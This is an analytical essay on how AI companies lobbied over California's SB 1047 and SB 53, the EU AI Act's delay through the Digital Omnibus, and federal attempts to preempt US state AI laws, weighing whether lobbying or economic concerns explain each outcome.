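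The House Democrats argued that methods for testing AI models were "still in their infancy", so the bill would require assessments that nobody yet knew how to do well. They also thought it neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. The objection about testing was strong in 2024, but supporters could answer that developers had already promised the White House to test their models, and that waiting for mature methods would leave companies to decide what was safe enough.

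The best-known academic critics had commercial interests. Li had founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, who predicted that the bill would help Chinese open-source models overtake American ones, had cofounded the AI company Databricks. Newspapers and politicians who quoted them as neutral experts should have mentioned these interests, although having them does not make the critics' arguments wrong.

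### Votes, polls and money

The state Senate approved an early version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the Assembly vote as 48–16 and the Senate vote as 30–9, while Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 and 29–9. The counts probably differ because California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over a summer of campaigning. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five or six more than the bill had received.

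Polls showed majority support for the bill, but the size of the majority depended on the question. Opponents published a poll with loaded wording, which supporters called biased. The two sides then agreed on neutral wording, and Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A national YouGov poll found support near 80%, Brice reported. The jointly worded poll is the better guide because neither side could slant the wording and it surveyed the people the law would affect. But supporting a bill when a pollster describes it is different from voting on it, and low public attention would have made a veto politically safe for Newsom.

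State filings show much less spending than the loud campaign against SB 1047 suggests. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September 2024, but CalMatters (2024) found that $9.75 million of it went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so covered everything else Google lobbied on, including more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its lobbying in the same quarter.

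OpenAI, which hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, spent nearly $140,000 in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz spent a record of about $300,000 in 2025, so it must have spent less in 2024. These sums total under $2 million, and some of that may have gone to lobbying on issues other than SB 1047. But they leave out trade associations and most of the public campaign. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's lobbying on the bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave" and that its efforts were "much more online and on social media".

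### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) argued in the veto message that covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied the same standards to a large model's basic functions as to uses in high-risk settings, and he wanted any rules to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument by conceding that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

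Supporters found the first reason hard to believe. As Astral Codex Ten points out, opponents had spent months worrying that the bill would cover small models, and supporters had promised that it would not. Hardly anyone had asked Newsom for a law that covered more small models. More charitably, Newsom may have wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it, as NetChoice (2024) and others had urged in a joint letter. Rules on use would do little to stop a terrorist group from using a model, since terrorists are unlikely to comply.

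The main evidence that lobbying caused the veto is that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, names the investor Ron Conway as one of Newsom's closest allies. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog also names Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. These ties and Andreessen Horowitz's choice of lobbyist show that opponents could reach Newsom and had favors to call in, but not that he would otherwise have signed the bill.

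Some evidence suggests that Newsom would not have signed SB 1047 even without the campaign against it. At an AI symposium in May, before Y Combinator's letter and much of the public campaign, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much. Other Democratic governors were also wary. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law reluctantly, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut stopped a similar bill by threatening a veto. Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways, and in the weeks before the veto he signed 17 AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes and labeling.

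Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto and gave a simpler explanation for it. He said Newsom watches the state's economy and sees technology as its "crown jewel". Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor in that position may protect an industry without being paid to. This explanation fits the entrenchment claim better than the story about donors does, because the influence comes from the jobs and tax revenue that the state would lose. The lobbying probably helped by making the threat to the economy seem larger and giving Newsom respectable Democrats to cite, but the available evidence cannot separate its effect from that of Newsom's existing beliefs.

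Quieter lobbying may have achieved more that year. A bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children won unanimous votes until a Senate committee lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove. Pluribus News reported that the changes closely followed Meta's recommendations. The bill's author then shelved it. The bill on discrimination by AI systems died in much the same way, also without a veto.

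### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener used the group's report to write SB 53, which his office said turned voluntary safety commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The bill kept SB 1047's idea that developers should publish a safety plan and follow it, but dropped most of what the industry had fought hardest.

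| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 operations |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
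| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally | Protects mainly staff who work on catastrophic risks |

SB 53's revenue threshold addressed the complaint about startups more directly than SB 1047 had. SB 53 also dropped the requirement that cloud providers identify their customers. Its maximum penalty is a tenth of the smallest maximum penalty under SB 1047, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The new law therefore relies mostly on publicity, since outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its published plan.

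Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it still preferred a federal law. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress remained opposed. OpenAI (2025) did not name the bill in its August letter to Newsom, but asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. Wiener wanted to make voluntary commitments binding, while OpenAI wanted voluntary agreements to count as compliance. The final law granted a small part of OpenAI's request by letting developers meet its incident reporting duty through a federal standard if the state approves one.

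Newsom could sign SB 53 without contradicting his veto of SB 1047 because the new bill followed advice he had commissioned and mainly required the largest developers to publish what they were already writing. Congress had still passed no safety law, which made it harder to argue that California should wait. Newsom presented the law as a way to protect the public while letting the industry grow.

The AI industry was richer in 2025 than in 2024, and some companies spent more in Sacramento. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying in 2025, its highest total since it began in 2010, and CalMatters reports that it put another $20 million into a committee to elect candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Anthropic spent just over $200,000 on state lobbying, more than OpenAI's $155,000. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, still became law, contrary to what the simplest version of the entrenchment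 claim would predict. But Wiener wrote it knowing that SB 1047 had been defeated, so the industry's success in 2024 probably explains some of what SB 53 leaves out.

Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that large political funds also have "a chilling effect" on legislators they have not yet targeted. Wiener has since run for Congress in a race that drew super PAC money. Opponents of state AI laws have asked Congress to override them.

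## The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union has nothing like American super PACs, and the officials who draft its laws do not run for election, so companies that wanted to weaken its AI Act had to work through meetings, position papers and friendly governments. They still won a delay in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. The EU kept its rules for the most capable models in force.

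The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a text. Companies can lobby all three, as well as national ministers.

### What the Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024, though most of its duties were set to apply later. Its rules for general-purpose models cover models that people can use for many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training a model took more than a set amount of computing power, its developer must also assess and reduce severe risks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, wrote that GPT-4 was then the only system above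 that threshold.

The high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, make it accurate and allow people to oversee it. The rules also apply to many companies outside the AI industry. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool must follow them even if it has never trained a frontier model.

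Neither set of rules limits how fast anyone develops AI, so the Act is not a slowdown.

### OpenAI's early requests

OpenAI lobbied in Brussels before it lobbied in Washington. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on documents that TIME obtained, reports that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

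OpenAI also made narrower requests in the paper. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and the ability to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

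The version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and lawmakers had added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable, since drafting a job advertisement is much less risky than rejecting an applicant.

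In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk purposes, rather than on the developers of the underlying models. That view largely prevailed, which gave many businesses that use AI their own reason to oppose the Act.

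### The push to exempt foundation models

Parliament's version put binding duties on the developers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. The final negotiations stalled on November 10, 2023, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models. Eight days later, the three governments circulated a paper proposing a code of conduct instead, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

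The EU's two largest countries, Germany and France, each had an AI company to protect. Fortune (2023) reported that Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, which had raised money from the software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch. France had Mistral, a startup with 22 employees, founded in April 2023. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. While in office in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness.

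Aleph Alpha met German ministers and senior officials 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a retreat with the whole cabinet in August. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the company's lobbying papers called for regulating uses of AI but not the models, and that the German government took up this point. The founder of a French startup, who had dined with President Macron, marveled on Twitter at how quickly his remarks had become a state announcement.

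In December 2023, negotiators removed most of the duties that Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights. They kept transparency rules for these models and stricter duties for the largest ones. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". France, Germany and Italy succeeded in making the law much weaker, but it was still binding, and they had asked for a code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore goes too far when it calls this a case of companies capturing the process.

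This episode fits the entrenchment claim poorly, because France and Germany were protecting an industry they hoped to have. Mistral had only 22 employees, so the French economy did not depend on it, and few users would have noticed if it had closed.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The public evidence that it had is thin. One journalist reported that American companies had lobbied less toward the end of the negotiations, but they may have seen that Mistral was already making their case.

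### The "stop the clock" letter

On July 3, 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They accepted the Act's aims but complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations". Dozens of startups, including Synthesia and Lovable, had called for a pause days earlier, according to BeBeez, a business news site.

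RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, of which 46 are companies and four are associations. At least a dozen of the companies are established businesses whose main product is not AI, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the airline Lufthansa, the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the energy company TotalEnergies, the sugar producer Südzucker and the jigsaw puzzle maker Ravensburger. Only a few signatories, such as Mistral, Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, are known mainly for training AI models. ASML makes chipmaking machines. Most of the rest are software companies, online businesses and startups.

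The entrenchment claim predicts that users of AI will join its developers, and many did here. But the signatories wanted to be able to "deploy AI at the scale required by global competition", which suggests ambition more than dependence, and they did not argue that they could no longer operate without AI. Many of them also had a direct reason to object, because a bank that uses AI to score borrowers or a large employer that uses it to screen applicants would have to comply with the high-risk rules. Companies opposed California's bill on discrimination by AI systems for similar reasons.

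The request to delay the rules for general-purpose models is better evidence for the claim. Those rules bind model developers, so a sugar producer would gain little from the delay unless it feared that its suppliers would raise prices or withhold products from Europe. The producer may also have signed a joint letter without caring about every demand in it.

The Commission refused within days, insisting that the deadlines were legally binding, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. On July 9, 52 experts and organizations urged it not to change its mind. RTTNews's *Meta Rejects EU AI Code, Calling It Regulatory Overreach* (2025) reported that Meta, continuing its opposition, refused on July 18 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Meta thought the code went "far beyond the AI Act".

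### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, less than five months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI and data protection laws. Parliament and the Council split off the AI part and agreed on it on May 7, 2026, after talks failed the week before. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied.

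| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | December 2, 2026 |

The law that delayed the AI Act also made it stricter by banning nudification apps, which turn pictures of real people into fake nude or sexual images without their consent. The ban covers AI systems intended for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. It also applies to child sexual abuse material.

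Other changes favored businesses that build AI into their products. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or performance does not count as high-risk. They also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The Commission must still write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2028.

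Frontier developers got less. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned lobbying paper in Germany's public lobbying register, called for a pause of the whole Act until at least August 2028, including the rules for general-purpose models. The new law left those rules unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe notes in its guide *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. On nudification, the paper asked for an exemption for systems with effective safeguards, and the law granted much of that request. But Parliament had already proposed such an exemption, so the paper may have made no difference.

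The Act lets a company decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, but requires it to register that system in a public database. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, two trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted to end this requirement, and the Commission proposed to delete it. Both Parliament and the Council restored it in their negotiating positions, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

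### Meetings and money

Companies that lobby EU institutions report their budgets to the EU's transparency register. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* summarizes an analysis of the register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German watchdog. The analysis found that the technology industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million by 2025, and that the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890. In the first half of 2025, technology companies reported meeting the Commission 146 times and members of Parliament 232 times.

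Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives a newer and much lower total of €73 million spent by large technology companies in 2026, but it covers fewer companies. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, which is well under half of what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025. These totals also include lobbying on data protection, competition and other digital rules, so they don't show how much went toward changing the AI Act.

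Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its earlier article, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), put the share at 86%. Some imbalance is normal, because companies have more staff to send and hold technical information that officials need.

Germany's lobbying register is more informative than the American one because it shows what a company asked for. Meta's entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) describes its request for a pause in applying the AI Act. Meta sent papers on this to members of the German parliament and two federal ministries in May and June 2025, then to the digital ministry again in February and March 2026. It spent about €1.4 million on all its lobbying in Germany in 2024.

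### Why the EU gave way

The watchdogs argue that lobbying explains the delay. In *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare the Commission's proposals with the industry's position papers. DigitalEurope and CCIA, another technology trade association, had both asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) notes that seven of the eight major changes in the comparison closely matched what large technology companies wanted. Such matches show that the Commission gave the industry much of what it wanted, but not that it did so because of the lobbying.

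The official explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready to apply the law. Technical standards turn the Act's general duties into tests a company can carry out, and the bodies writing them were late, as were many national authorities. Digital Watch reported in *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* that the Commission also missed its February 2, 2026, deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

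This explanation fits what the EU chose to delay. It postponed the high-risk rules, for which standards were missing, and kept the rules for general-purpose models, for which it had a finished code of practice. If lobbying by frontier developers had decided the matter, the EU would probably have delayed the general-purpose rules too. However, missing standards do not explain the special treatment of machinery, and industry was partly responsible for the standards being late. In its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), EDRi complained that companies were asking for more time because of a standards process in which they played the main part, though this does not show that they stalled on purpose.

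Pressure from Washington probably made a delay more attractive. Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation as "excessive" in February 2025, and the watchdogs say the Trump administration backed the campaign for a pause. But American companies develop most of the leading general-purpose models, and the EU did not postpone the rules for those models. It did give German machine makers a concession, but this mattered much less to Washington.

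Europe's worry about its economy fits more of the evidence. The Commission presented the changes as "simplification" that would protect competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) connects this language to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, but thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time. Raposo believes the Act overregulates and wanted deeper reform. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, businesses found the changes too slow, while digital rights groups thought they went too far.

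European governments relaxed the rules out of fear of falling behind, because they thought their companies used and built too little AI. This is almost the reverse of the entrenchment claim, which is that governments become unable to restrict a technology they already depend on. The delay could still produce entrenchment later. Companies now have 16 more months to build AI into hiring and lending before the high-risk rules apply, and if they come to rely on it, they will have a stronger case for another delay in 2027.

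The data protection half of the Digital Omnibus was still in dispute in October 2026. The Commission's proposal would make it easier to train AI on personal data without people's consent. In *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, Duffy (2026) describes a large lobbying campaign by technology companies to weaken data protection, with support from the German and Irish governments.

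## The campaign to override state AI laws

Companies had asked the EU to delay a single law that covered all its member states. Congress had passed no comparable law, so the only binding safety rules written for American frontier developers came from states such as California. Since 2025, much of the industry has asked the federal government to override those state rules.

Whether overriding state AI laws would weaken regulation depends on what replaces them. If Congress sets federal rules in their place, regulation moves to Washington, and people in states with no AI law may gain protection. If it sets no rules, developers answer only to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. Early attempts to override state laws included no federal rules, but later ones included some in exchange for the states' powers.

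| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None directly, but it threatens lawsuits and lost funding | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
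| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Similar, plus emergency orders |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Laws on frontier AI | Outside evaluations, with court orders to block a model |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Outside evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

### The ten-year moratorium

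In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

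A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously do that. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding from BEAD, a federal broadband program. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording also put the program's original $42 billion at risk.

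Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to keep the moratorium. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, opposed the moratorium.

Forty state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters to Congress opposing the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI copies of singers' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but she soon abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

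The vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Two days earlier, a five-year ban had looked likely to pass. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

State officials organized against the clause in the budget bill, so the public, which had barely heard of it, did not have to. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and they already had staff, national associations and the attention of their senators. The companies therefore faced another concentrated interest, rather than the unorganized public that Olson's theory suggests a few rich companies should beat.

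### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI, so that companies would not face fifty different sets of state rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes this demand and argues that meeting it will take votes from both parties. Jung works at TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favors light regulation of technology.

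Republicans in Congress were by then circulating language to preempt state AI laws again, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, so members often attach measures to it that would fail alone. But the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held only 53 seats. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, and in early December the House leaders left it out of the bill.

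Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Any state whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose its leftover BEAD money, meaning whatever remained once the state had paid for its broadband networks. This revived the link between AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

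The order could not cancel a state law. To overturn one, the task force must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no AI statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy and civil liberties advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

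On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI. Under the proposal, federal regulation would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Under the doctrine of implied preemption, courts can strike down state laws that obstruct a federal one even when Congress never mentioned the states. But the FTC would have to show a conflict, and a policy statement creates no new law for a state law to conflict with. EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

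### Pressure on the states

A lawsuit or a threat to funding can still work if a state gives in before a judge decides. Colorado is the closest example. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

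It is hard to say how much the suits contributed, because Polis had signed the original law reluctantly and Colorado had postponed it once before. The suits probably strengthened people in the state who already wanted to weaken the law. xAI's legal fees don't appear in any lobbying report, so lobbying figures leave out this means of influence.

The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, an early target of the administration's campaign against state rules. Fiefia publicly defied the White House and ran for the state Senate while criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he won his race on the day of the June 2026 primaries and said he would keep working on AI. Other Republican legislators could see that defying Trump on AI had not ended Fiefia's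 career, though one local race proves little about how voters view AI.

Connecticut also went ahead with a broad AI bill, SB 5, despite opposition from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade associations that had asked the EU for a delay. CCIA objected at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill. Lamont had stopped an earlier AI bill two years before by threatening a veto, but he signed SB 5, even though the industry had become much richer in the meantime.

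### The argument for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, leads the industry's public case for a single national standard. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to CCIA. A company that offers the same model everywhere has to find out which of these laws cover it and what each requires. CCIA asked Lamont to veto SB 5, warning that it would contribute to "a fragmented regulatory environment".

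CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be added tax revenue, which he attributes to faster AI adoption. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in taxes, so the estimate implies that state laws would otherwise cost the economy more than $3 trillion. That is a large effect to attribute to state laws, some of which cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

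The case for overriding state laws is more persuasive without the number. A large developer can pay lawyers to follow fifty legislatures, while a startup may have none on staff. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) points out that it applies to open-source projects and startups as well as frontier labs. If several states passed their own versions, each with a different form, the burden would be heaviest for the smallest developers, relative to their size. But this argument does little to support overriding SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

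State rules can also affect people outside the state. A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Ohio, so Californian legislators may end up deciding what Ohioans can use. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, stress the reverse problem that AI risks "don't stop at state lines", so a state that regulates well remains exposed to developers elsewhere. These cross-state effects are a good reason for Congress to pass a law but a weaker basis for a lawsuit, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

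The word "patchwork" also blurs the difference between rules that vary and rules that conflict. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The rules would conflict only if one state required what another prohibited. Variation still costs money, but a company can often keep the cost down by following the strictest rule everywhere.

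EPIC objects mainly to the substance of what Washington has offered. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed it the same day, saying it underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A single standard is simpler for companies whether it is strict or weak, so the benefit of uniformity doesn't determine how strict the standard should be.

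State officials gave a different reply in their 2025 letters, saying they were protecting people while Congress did nothing. Later events support them, since the federal bills of 2026 draw on frontier safety laws from California, New York and Illinois, all of which took their final form after the Senate removed the moratorium. If the moratorium had survived, those states could not have enforced their laws without violating a federal ban or giving up federal money, and Congress would have had fewer examples to copy.

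### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan made the first serious attempt to pair preemption with safety rules. On June 4, 2026, they and two more members from each party released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted a law that would survive changes of government. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that policy for "a technology this transformative" would last only if both parties wrote it.

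*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a "remarkable shift" in the politics of AI to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and computer security. Before that, Bullock writes, the Trump administration had dealt with AI's national security risks mainly by dismissing them and trying to preempt state safety laws.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow plans to reduce catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have had to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their plans reduced the risks enough. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the law.

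In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, privacy and product liability, would have stayed in force. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "preempt" AB 2013 and part of a California law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video, but "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill makes no distinction between preempting and federalizing a law. The requirements of a federalized state law would remain in effect only to the extent that Congress had copied them into the federal law.

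The exchange had benefits for Californians, because the federal version would have been stricter than SB 53 on audits and fines. But California could not have gone further, because a new bill like SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers before they began training, would almost certainly have counted as a law on development.

Safety groups thought the bill gave up too much by preempting state AI laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards. He said the bill would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI also campaigns for safeguards, praised the draft's attention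 to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was so sweeping.

Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged, since the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. A temporary ban carries less risk than a permanent one, but three years is a long time in AI, and the states could not have responded to a new danger in model development until the ban expired.

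The industry was also divided over the draft, the first detailed proposal for the single national standard that companies had spent a year requesting. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, praised it and said it looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation". But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it.

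Companies that merely use AI had less at stake. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* said they would still need to keep inventories of their AI systems, review risks, report incidents and supervise the results. The draft left states free to regulate use, so a hospital or bank could expect little relief. The best-known advocates of preemption were trade associations, the White House and Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors.

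### The trip to Austin

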